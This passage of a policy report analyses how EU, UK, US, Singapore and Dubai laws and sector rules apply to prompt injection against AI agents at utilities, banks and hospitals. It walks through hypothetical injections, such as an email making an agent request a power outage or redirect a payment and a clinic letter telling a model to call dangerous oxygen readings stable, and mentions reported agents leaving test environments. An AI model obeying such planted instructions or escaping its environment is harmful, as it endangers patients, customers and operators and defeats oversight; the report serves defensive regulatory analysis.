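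The builder of the distributor's original agent would probably describe it as a tool for handling correspondence efficiently. But a malfunction could cut the power to someone's ventilator, which brings the agent within the exception. The builder could answer that Annex III covers only systems "intended" as safety components and that nobody intended this one to be. That answer is risky under the new definition, because a component can meet the definition's second test through the consequences of failure alone.

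Removing the outage tool weakens the case for calling the agent high-risk, but the agent still sorts incoming email, and filing a report of a damaged power line as routine could leave someone in danger. The builder would have a much better argument that the agent is not high-risk if the distributor routed such reports around it. Article 6(3) also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market.

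Under Article 25, the distributor would become the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or changed the purpose of an ordinary system so that it became high-risk. Connecting an outage tool to a product sold for drafting letters could well be such a change, and Article 15 would then bind the distributor.

### What the operator must do

An operator that has not become a provider does not owe the Article 15 duty. Article 26 instead requires it to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. It must also keep the logs it controls and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

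Much therefore depends on the instructions for use. A distributor breaches Article 26 if it puts outside email in the same prompt as the outage tool when the builder's instructions forbid it. If the instructions don't cover this, the distributor could follow them faithfully and still run a dangerous agent.

An operator that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This wording suits the problem of biased data better than that of untrusted content, because a contractor's email containing a hidden instruction may still be relevant and representative.

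Article 14 adds that the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on its output automatically. This concern is well placed, since users of Claude Code approve the great majority of permission prompts. However, neither article limits how many requests a reviewer can receive in a day.

The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these provider and operator duties. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. The myctrl.tools compliance guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the same figures but an outdated deadline of 2 August 2026.

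### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties on Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review also reports. The duties on high-risk AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 15 and 26 are delayed by the same amount, so an operator gets the same extra time as the provider.

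The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date. Providers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

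Whether an agent keeps the exemption depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Builders often replace the underlying model, and the new model can be much more or less resistant to injection than the old one. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance. On that reading, many model replacements would end the exemption. A thorough security redesign might also end it, which gives providers a reason to leave a weak design alone.

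Until then, the AI Act requires the distributor to do little that is relevant to prompt injection. Article 4 already requires operators to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus added that they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### The largest models

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

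The article has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines under it of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

Article 55 offers limited protection against prompt injection. Its cybersecurity duty chiefly protects the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access, and an injected email does not steal the model, leak it or give anyone unauthorised access to it. The duty to test adversarially is more useful, but it concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm, and an outage at one distributor would be unlikely to qualify. The same weakness in agents at hundreds of utilities might, so a developer whose model many utilities use would be wise to test for it.

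### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its security duties fall on the manufacturer, which here is the application builder. The Act covers an agent installed as software and the remote processing that software depends on. It generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a website, so whether the builder has these duties can depend on how it delivers the agent.

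From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design products with an appropriate level of cybersecurity, based on a risk assessment. The annex is more detailed than Article 15 of the AI Act and requires secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface, measures that reduce the impact of an incident, and security updates during a support period that is normally at least five years. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

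The annex also requires, where applicable and on the basis of the risk assessment, that products go on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is well known in the field and nobody can remove it, so a literal reading of this rule could bar every agent that reads outside text.

The Act's definitions suggest a more workable reading. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions. A builder could argue that injection is not exploitable in this sense when a deterministic safeguard stops the model from doing anything harmful. That argument would be much harder to make for the original agent, in which any outside email could reach the outage tool. If regulators accept this reading, the rule would favor builders who limit what an agent can do over those who only train or filter it.

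Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus has now written this rule into the AI Act as well, but the Cyber Resilience Act sets the conditions, and the product's declaration of conformity must show that the product achieves the protection Article 15 requires. A builder who secures the software's passwords and updates but ignores injected instructions cannot expect to meet both laws.

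### Essential services under NIS2

NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) is the law most likely to bind the distributor already. It covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in listed sectors including energy, transport, health, water, banking and public administration. It applies to the organisation's network and information systems, whether or not they contain AI.

Article 21 requires appropriate and proportionate measures to manage security risks. An organisation must take account of the state of the art, the cost, its exposure to risk and the likely severity of an incident, including the effect on society. The measures must cover ten areas at minimum. Several bear directly on the agent: risk analysis, access control, supplier security, secure acquisition and development, and procedures for checking whether the measures work. The article doesn't mention language models,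 but giving an agent that reads strangers' email the power to request outages looks like a failure of access control.

Under Article 20, the organisation's management must approve these measures, oversee them and take training. National law must allow managers to be held liable for infringements. The distributor's board therefore cannot treat the agent's permissions as a purely technical matter. For "essential" entities, which include most large organisations in the most critical sectors, national law must set the maximum fine at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, or higher. For "important" entities, the maximum must be at least €7 million or 1.4%.

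The directive binds companies only through national legislation, which member states had to adopt by 17 October 2024. Some, including Ireland, are late. A forthcoming National Cyber Security Act will transpose the directive in Ireland, according to the *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from NCSC-IE, the country's national cyber security centre. A distributor in Dublin and one in a country that has already transposed the directive can therefore have different duties for the same agent.

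The Irish document also shows how a law can come to cover prompt injection without naming it. It lists injection among the main threats to public bodies that use AI, and it treats the AI Act, NIS2 and GDPR as a combined set of obligations. After this warning from the national authority, an organisation could hardly claim that it had no reason to consider the attack in its risk analysis. Many may still be unprepared, since NCSC-IE found that few of the bodies it surveyed had AI-specific monitoring.

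The application builder may have its own NIS2 duty if it hosts the agent as a cloud service or manages it for customers. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets much more detailed requirements for such companies.

### Personal data under GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, binds both the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Each must provide security appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. The measures may include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing. Fines for breaching the article can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

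In a case like EchoLeak, the customer whose files were exposed would usually be the controller and Microsoft the processor, and both would owe the duty of appropriate security. Only Microsoft could repair Copilot, but the customer could limit which mailboxes and folders Copilot could read. The duty can only require the customer to do what is within its power, so a regulator would reasonably look at those permissions.

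The EU's Court of Justice has explained how to judge whether security measures were appropriate, in a case that arose after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019. The court held in December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. This rule suits prompt injection, which nobody can eliminate. An operator that suffers an injection has a defence, provided it can explain why it gave the agent the access it had.

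### One agent under several laws

None of the provisions in this table names prompt injection. Each fine is the higher of the two amounts unless the law favours small companies.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | What it demands | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Appropriate cybersecurity; resilience to outside manipulation | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
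| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator of a high-risk system | Use according to instructions; competent oversight; monitoring | €15 million or 3% | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing; protection of the model | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025; fines a year later |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | Secure design; updates; no known exploitable vulnerabilities | €15 million or 2.5% | 11 December 2027 for the design duties |
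| NIS2, Articles 20 and 21 | Organisation in a listed sector | Proportionate risk management, approved by the board | At least €10 million or 2% for essential entities | National law, due by October 2024 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controller and processor of personal data | Security appropriate to the risk | €10 million or 2% | 25 May 2018 |

Which of these laws matters most depends on what the attack does. If an injected email makes the distributor's agent send a stranger the list of customers with medical equipment at home, health data have leaked and GDPR applies in full. NIS2 probably also applies, because the distributor gave the agent too much access. Once the data protection authority has fined the distributor, the NIS2 authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct.

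If the email causes an outage instead, it may not leak any personal data, so GDPR adds little and the relevant duties come mainly from NIS2. In December 2026, the EU's strongest security duties for this agent fall on the distributor, even though the builder made many of the decisions that created the danger. From December 2027, the builder could also be asked under Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act why its product allowed the outage.

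### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but two of its laws impose security duties without mentioning prompt injection. The UK GDPR keeps Article 32, and the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, with fines of up to £17 million.

Four regulators have addressed agents directly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of those who deploy it. In a letter to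 ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms bringing such agents to market.

The principle rules out the excuse that "the agent did it", and it presumably applies to an outage planner as well as a shopping assistant. But the statement creates no new duty, it concerns agents that act for individuals, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, is not a member of the forum. An earlier DRCF paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, is also exploratory. According to Kiteworks' *UK Regulators Warn on AI Compliance Risks*, the paper includes prompt injection among seven kinds of compliance risk and carries a disclaimer against reading it as policy. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, still advises companies to read the paper.

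The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change the underlying law and extend the 2018 regime to data centres, among others. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about the measures organisations must take. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November but, four days later, still describes the Bill as proposed legislation. Operators should not yet treat the Bill's duties as law.

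The government added AI to the Bill late. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent their recurrence, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both accounts can be correct, because the government could take broad powers for a limited purpose. The secondary legislation would determine what builders and operators must do about prompt injection.

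### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI security or on the security of personal data. The nearest substitute is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this rule against companies with poor data security for about twenty years. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC proceed with its case against the hotel group Wyndham, from which hackers had stolen customers' payment card details.

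Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most businesses but excludes banks and most non-profits, and many American hospitals are non-profits. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, and a company that breaks the order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been reluctant to apply Section 5 to AI before anyone has shown harm. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later vacated that order under his leadership. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes how Ferguson's message shifted after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 25 September 2026, Ferguson said that existing law should come first and criticised companies for describing agents as if they were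 people to escape liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

Prompt injection complicates this comparison because an attacker told the tool what to do. The company's fault would be leaving the tool open to a stranger's instructions. That is closer to the Wyndham case, in which outsiders also did the damage, and the FTC could bring such a claim without a new legal theory. But Ferguson insists on actual injury, so a flaw like EchoLeak, with no known victims, might not persuade him to act.

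The press reported at the end of September that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that it reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Its outcome could show what the agency regards as reasonable. For now, no FTC rule requires companies to keep detailed logs of who authorised each task. Zweifel-Keegan advises that companies need such logs, but he infers this from Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story".

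State laws fill part of the gap. California requires businesses that hold certain personal information about its residents to maintain reasonable security, and New York's SHIELD Act does much the same, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. A Massachusetts regulation goes further and requires a written security programme and, where technically feasible, encryption of personal information on laptops. All three protect personal information, so none would help much if an email containing a prompt injection caused a power cut without leaking any such information.

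### Singapore's designated systems

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 instead places duties on the owners of particular computer systems, which a government commissioner designates as critical information infrastructure by written notice. The designated systems belong to eleven sectors, including energy, water, health care and banking. An owner must follow codes of practice, assess its risks every year and arrange an audit at least every two years. Under the Act as enacted, an owner that fails to carry out the assessment or audit faces a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison or both.

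An owner in Singapore therefore learns by letter that the Act applies, while a European builder has to work out for itself whether its agent is a safety component. But designation can miss a dangerous connection. The commissioner might designate the software that controls the network and overlook a correspondence agent that sends requests to that software. In its annual risk assessment, the owner would then have to trace the path from the designated software back to the agent.

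### "Appropriate" security or a detailed rule

Nearly all these laws require security that is "appropriate", "reasonable" or "proportionate", which is broad enough to cover attacks that didn't exist when the laws were written. Article 32 of GDPR, for example, applies to prompt injection without amendment, although GDPR is several years older than the term. A detailed rule can go out of date much faster. If a legislature had required builders to mark untrusted text in the prompt, companies could have kept complying after adaptive attacks broke that defence. The Massachusetts regulation's specific requirements, such as laptop encryption, are easy to check, but encrypting a laptop doesn't stop an agent from obeying a malicious email.

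The disadvantage of a broad duty is that the distributor can't be sure before an attack what security the duty requires, and a regulator will judge its choices in hindsight. In 2018 a US appeals court objected to this kind of vagueness when it threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required the company to make its security reasonable without specifying what to do or stop doing.

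The EU's experience supports this. It postponed Article 15 largely because the technical standards were late, and it acknowledged in the recitals that their delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But the GDPR's equally broad duty has worked since 2018 without mandatory standards. Companies can evidently comply with a general rule once regulators and courts have issued enough decisions on it, but they have issued hardly any on prompt injection.

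It is better to keep the broad duty and add a few specific requirements that will still apply when the technology changes, which a rule naming a particular filter would not. One rule that would probably last is that every operator of a critical system must list the paths from untrusted content to dangerous actions. Another is that no such action may go ahead based on untrusted text alone. The distributor's original agent would have failed both requirements, and an inspector could have established this without knowing how the model worked.

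## Added duties in finance, health care and energy

Banks, hospitals and power companies have additional security duties set by their own regulators, on top of the general ones. A sector regulator can require a mock attack on live systems, or security documentation before a company sells a product. But sector rules usually cover a particular kind of service or equipment, so an agent that reads email may fall outside them.

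### Financial firms in the European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms in the EU. For these firms, its rules on managing and reporting technology risk replace the corresponding rules in NIS2. DORA doesn't mention prompt injection and has no separate rules for language models. But it covers digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, and a language model that a bank uses over the internet easily fits that description.

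Suppose a bank buys an agent that reads customers' emails and prepares payments, and an email containing injected instructions makes it prepare a payment to the attacker. Under Article 28 of DORA, a firm that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation. The bank may have a contractual claim against the application builder, but it can't have the builder or the model developer answer to its supervisor in its place.

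Before signing the contract, the bank must assess the supplier and consider whether it already depends too heavily on that company. It must also decide whether the service supports a "critical or important function", and payments are clearly one. Once the agent is running, the bank must test it at least once a year, as it must every system that supports such a function. It must also reassess the risk after each major change.

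Firms selected by supervisors must also undergo a more demanding exercise, called threat-led penetration testing, at least every three years. Specialists study who would attack the firm and how, then imitate those attackers against its live systems for at least twelve weeks, with only a few of its staff aware of the test. If the test includes suppliers, the firm must arrange for them to take part. DORA doesn't require testers to try the obvious attack on the payment agent, which is to send it emails. The builder may also replace the model several times between tests, so the annual tests and the reassessment after major changes are better suited to prompt injection.

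The industry has been more specific than the legislation. In a June paper on agents, the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR, 2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the distinctive risks of agents. It recommends least privilege, human approval and "circuit breakers" for high-impact actions, and records that trace each action from end to end. A supervisor could reasonably ask a bank which of these measures it has adopted.

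### Banks in the United States

American banks have less guidance. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the OCC says, they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

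American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must decide for themselves how to handle AI agents. They still have to manage the risk. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, points out that the guidance leaves it to a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

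Including agents would have had a limited effect. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as confirming that it sets no enforceable standards. Model-risk guidance is also not well suited to prompt injection. A bank checks a credit-scoring model by comparing the defaults it predicted with those that occurred. A similar check on the payment agent could show high accuracy without revealing that a stranger's email can redirect a payment.

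The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships is more useful. It leaves a bank responsible for operating safely even when it relies on a supplier, and recommends checks before the contract and monitoring afterwards. The security guidelines under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law, impose the firmest duty. They require a written, board-approved programme to protect customer information, regular tests of its key controls and oversight of suppliers. They would apply if the agent leaked account details. If the agent sent money to a thief without leaking anything, the agencies would have to rely more on their general power to stop "unsafe or unsound practices". KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise weak model risk management when they link it to such practices.

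None of these texts names prompt injection. According to KPMG, the agencies planned in April to request information on AI models, including agents.

### Singapore's guidelines for all financial AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including the forms the American agencies left out. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the measure, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, confirms that they cover agents.

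The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risk, with clear accountability. Its requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Those on life-cycle controls, the most relevant to prompt injection, do not apply until 7 October 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), which describes the earlier draft, lists testing, cybersecurity and human oversight among these controls.

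MAS's consultation paper of November 2025 named prompt injection and data poisoning as ways to compromise a generative model's responses, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). With an agent, a compromised action is a greater danger than a compromised response. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

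The final guidelines also hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This wording is broad enough to cover a language model that a supplier adds to ordinary customer-service software after a bank has bought it. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses how risky an institution is.

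### Authority and outcomes in the Dubai paper

In 2026 the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which supervises firms in the emirate's international financial centre, published *Frontier and agentic AI*. The paper creates no duties and states that it is neither guidance nor a sign of future requirements, but it deals with agents more directly than the American guidance or DORA does.

Its analysis starts with what the deployed system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect. Two banks could use an identical model and face very different risks because one lets it draft letters and the other lets it release payments. It also covers whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. The agent in Hossain and colleagues' example, which emailed raw invoice rows to an approved auditor, would pass a check on permitted actions but fail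 one on outcomes. Bank supervisors in any country could add a check on outcomes without new legislation.

### A medical device that contains a language model

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they reach the American market and holds manufacturers responsible for their security. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers to submit security evidence when they seek the FDA's authorisation for a "cyber device". Such a device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The section does not mention language models or prompt injection, but a connected device that relies on a language model will almost always qualify.

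The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. In guidance updated in June 2025, the FDA recommends including a threat model, which describes how someone could attack the device, and penetration test results.

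Suppose a bedside monitor measures a patient's oxygen level. Each morning it sends the night's readings and recent notes from the patient's record to a language model, which writes a summary for the nurses. One of the notes, a referral letter from an outside clinic, contains a hidden instruction to describe the patient's oxygen as stable. If the model follows it, a nurse who relies on the summary could miss a night of dangerous readings.

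The manufacturer's threat model should trace the path from the letter to the summary, and its testers should plant instructions in sample notes. The best protection is to have ordinary software print the lowest reading, taken straight from the sensor, next to the summary, and to have the alarm work without the model.

The software list and the patching duty in the file fit such a device awkwardly. If the model runs on its developer's servers, a list of the software in the monitor may omit the model, which is the component that is easiest to manipulate. The FDA interprets "related systems" broadly enough to include update servers and connections to a hospital's network, so the manufacturer would be wise to describe the hosted model too. The duty to supply patches is harder to apply, because no patch removes prompt injection. The law requires regular updates for known "unacceptable" vulnerabilities,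 and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. A manufacturer could argue that the remaining risk is acceptable if the true reading always appears beside the model's summary, but that argument would fail if the nurse saw only the summary.

The model may also change after the FDA has authorised the device. The manufacturer therefore needs either the developer to keep one version available or the FDA to approve in advance a plan for later changes.

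### Hospital software outside the FDA's rules

Much of the software a hospital uses is not a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded most administrative and record-keeping software from the definition, along with some tools that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice. An agent that sorts patients' messages, books appointments and drafts letters would often fall outside the definition. Its builder then doesn't have to submit a security file, even though hidden text in a message could make the agent cancel a scan or mark a report of chest pain as routine.

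The main federal security duty in that case comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The rule binds the hospital and any supplier that handles patient data for it, and unlike the FTC Act it applies fully to non-profit hospitals. It requires a risk analysis, access controls and periodic evaluation, but it doesn't mention prompt injection. It protects data against improper alteration as well as disclosure, so it would cover an agent that falsified a patient's record. It is less certain that the rule would cover misfiling the message about chest pain, because the message itself is unaltered.

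The larger gap is that nobody outside the hospital has to examine the agent before staff start using it. When buying the software, a hospital can partly close this gap by asking the builder for the threat model and test results that the FDA would expect for a device. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get them.

### AI in operational technology

Operational technology, such as the switches on a power network, is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary advice for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers language models and agents and lists prompt injection as a risk.

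CISA and its partners want operators to test an AI system on separate equipment before they connect it to a live process. Once it is connected, operators should log its inputs and outputs, have specialists attack it regularly and be able to return to manual control or conventional automation. The logs should distinguish the AI from people and ordinary machines. At the distributor, this would help an investigator quickly establish that the agent, not a planner, had requested an outage.

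The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Whether that applies to the distributor's original agent depends on where operational technology begins. The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges an industrial company's systems in levels, from field equipment at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They expect language models to be mostly on the business networks, where an agent that reads email would be.

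How the agent's requests are handled matters more than where the agent sits on that diagram. If a planner reviews each request and an engineer then operates the switches, the agent is an office tool. If the planning software passes requests straight to the control system, an outside email can affect the switches. The agencies' definition of operational technology includes systems that manage physical equipment, so in that case it would arguably cover both the planning software and the agent.

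Even if the agent is formally outside the scope, the original design also conflicts with another of their recommendations. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back into it, but the distributor's outage tool sends requests towards that network.

Even without the tool, the agent can put the control network at risk. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors email to download malware. An attacker who got into the office network this way could then look for a route to the switches, so the distributor still needs to keep the office and control networks apart.

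### The North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. American companies must assess their most important systems for vulnerabilities at least every fifteen months and have a plan for managing security risks from suppliers. They can face penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. The standards do not mention language models or prompt injection.

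They are also unlikely to cover the outage agent if the distributor is an American company, because they protect the bulk power system, which by federal law excludes local distribution. That system is broadly the generators and the lines of 100 kilovolts or more. They apply to a distributor only for certain equipment, such as automatic systems that can disconnect at least 300 megawatts of demand to save the wider grid.

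The standards would cover a transmission company but might not cover an agent used in its office. The core standards apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within fifteen minutes. A control-room computer meets that test, but an agent that requests an outage days in advance normally doesn't, even if that outage would do as much harm as an immediate one.

The agent's ability to search network records may bring it under the standards more readily than its outage tool does, because companies must restrict access to information that could help someone attack their protected systems. If the records contain such information, giving them to an agent that also answers strangers' emails could be a violation.

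European electricity distributors have a separate cybersecurity code, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, but it applies only to companies that the authorities identify as important to cross-border electricity flows. A small local distributor may never be notified that it is covered, and its security duties would then come from NIS2.

### When many suppliers use one model

| Rules | Who answers to the regulator | Are language models covered? | Evidence before use | Evidence afterwards | Is prompt injection named? |
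|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firm | Yes, as technology services | Supplier and risk assessment | Annual tests; mock attacks for selected firms | No |
| US bank guidance | Bank | Not by the model-risk guidance | Supplier checks | Monitoring; tests of controls on customer data | No |
| MAS guidelines | Financial institution | Yes, including agents | Risk assessment and testing | Monitoring | In the 2025 consultation |
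| Section 524B | Device manufacturer | Yes, in connected devices | Security file for the FDA | Monitoring and updates | No |
| CISA principles (voluntary) | Nobody; they advise operators | Yes, including agents | Tests away from live equipment | Logs and regular attack tests | Yes |
| North American grid standards | Grid company | Only as part of a protected system | Supplier risk plan | Regular vulnerability assessments | No |

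All the binding rules here leave the regulated company responsible for what its suppliers provide. This is sensible because the company chooses what to connect and the regulator already has power over it. But a bank or device manufacturer can't retrain a model it rents, and it may not know which model a product uses.

The problem grows when many companies depend on the same model. Suppose ten banks buy agents from five builders, all of which use one developer's model. An attacker who finds wording that works against one agent can try it on the other nine. Each bank's supervisor may find that the bank chose its supplier carefully, yet see no sign of the shared weakness. The DFSA warns that varied direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same models, and in Britain the DRCF identifies heavy dependence on a few model providers as a risk to resilience.

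DORA goes furthest towards dealing with many firms' dependence on one supplier. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors behind critical functions, so supervisors can in principle count how many banks depend on one model. EU authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The American grid regulator has no comparable power over software suppliers, and the FDA deals with the device manufacturer.

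Sharing a supplier also has advantages, since a single repair can protect every customer, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. But customers may also all have to stop using a shared model at once. The DFSA cautions that defensive steps that protect one institution can add to the disruption when many take them together. If a new attack led every utility to disconnect the same model at once, each would need enough trained staff to do the work by hand. Regulators could prepare by asking every operator which model its agents depend on and how long it could manage without it.

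## Standards and official guidance that define adequate security

The laws and sector rules that apply to the distributor's agent mostly require "appropriate" security, but few explain what that means for software that reads email from strangers. Standards bodies and government security agencies are starting to supply that detail. Nearly all their documents are voluntary, but ignoring one may still count against a company under a law or contract, or in court.

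### How a voluntary document gains force

European product law has the most formal method of defining adequate security. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission has listed a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls this a presumption of conformity. A provider can choose another method, but it must then prove compliance without that presumption.

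NIS2 gives standards a weaker role, but one that already matters to the distributor. Article 21 requires organisations to take account of "relevant European and international standards", where applicable, when they choose security measures. The distributor doesn't have to follow any particular standard, but a supervisor can ask why it departed from a European standard on AI security.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful organisations do. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Long, Blythe and colleagues, 2026) already describes a voluntary British code on AI security as establishing minimum standards. Meeting a standard isn't conclusive, however. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case that American lawyers still cite, two tugs lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few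 tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An operator could therefore meet every clause of a standard and still lose if the standard omitted an obvious safeguard.

Some American states explicitly link security standards to liability. Ohio, for example, gives a business a defence to certain data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. This defence would help a comparable American distributor after a data leak but not after an outage.

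The simplest way to make a standard binding is to write it into a contract. If the distributor's contract requires the builder to meet a named version of a standard, failing to meet it is a breach. The AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks AI standards, recommends using the new European standard in this way. In the United States, federal agencies must choose their security controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so whatever NIST adds for AI agents will also affect the agencies' suppliers.

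### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, intending it to become the basis for an international standard. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to meet the code. The government then took both texts to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing.

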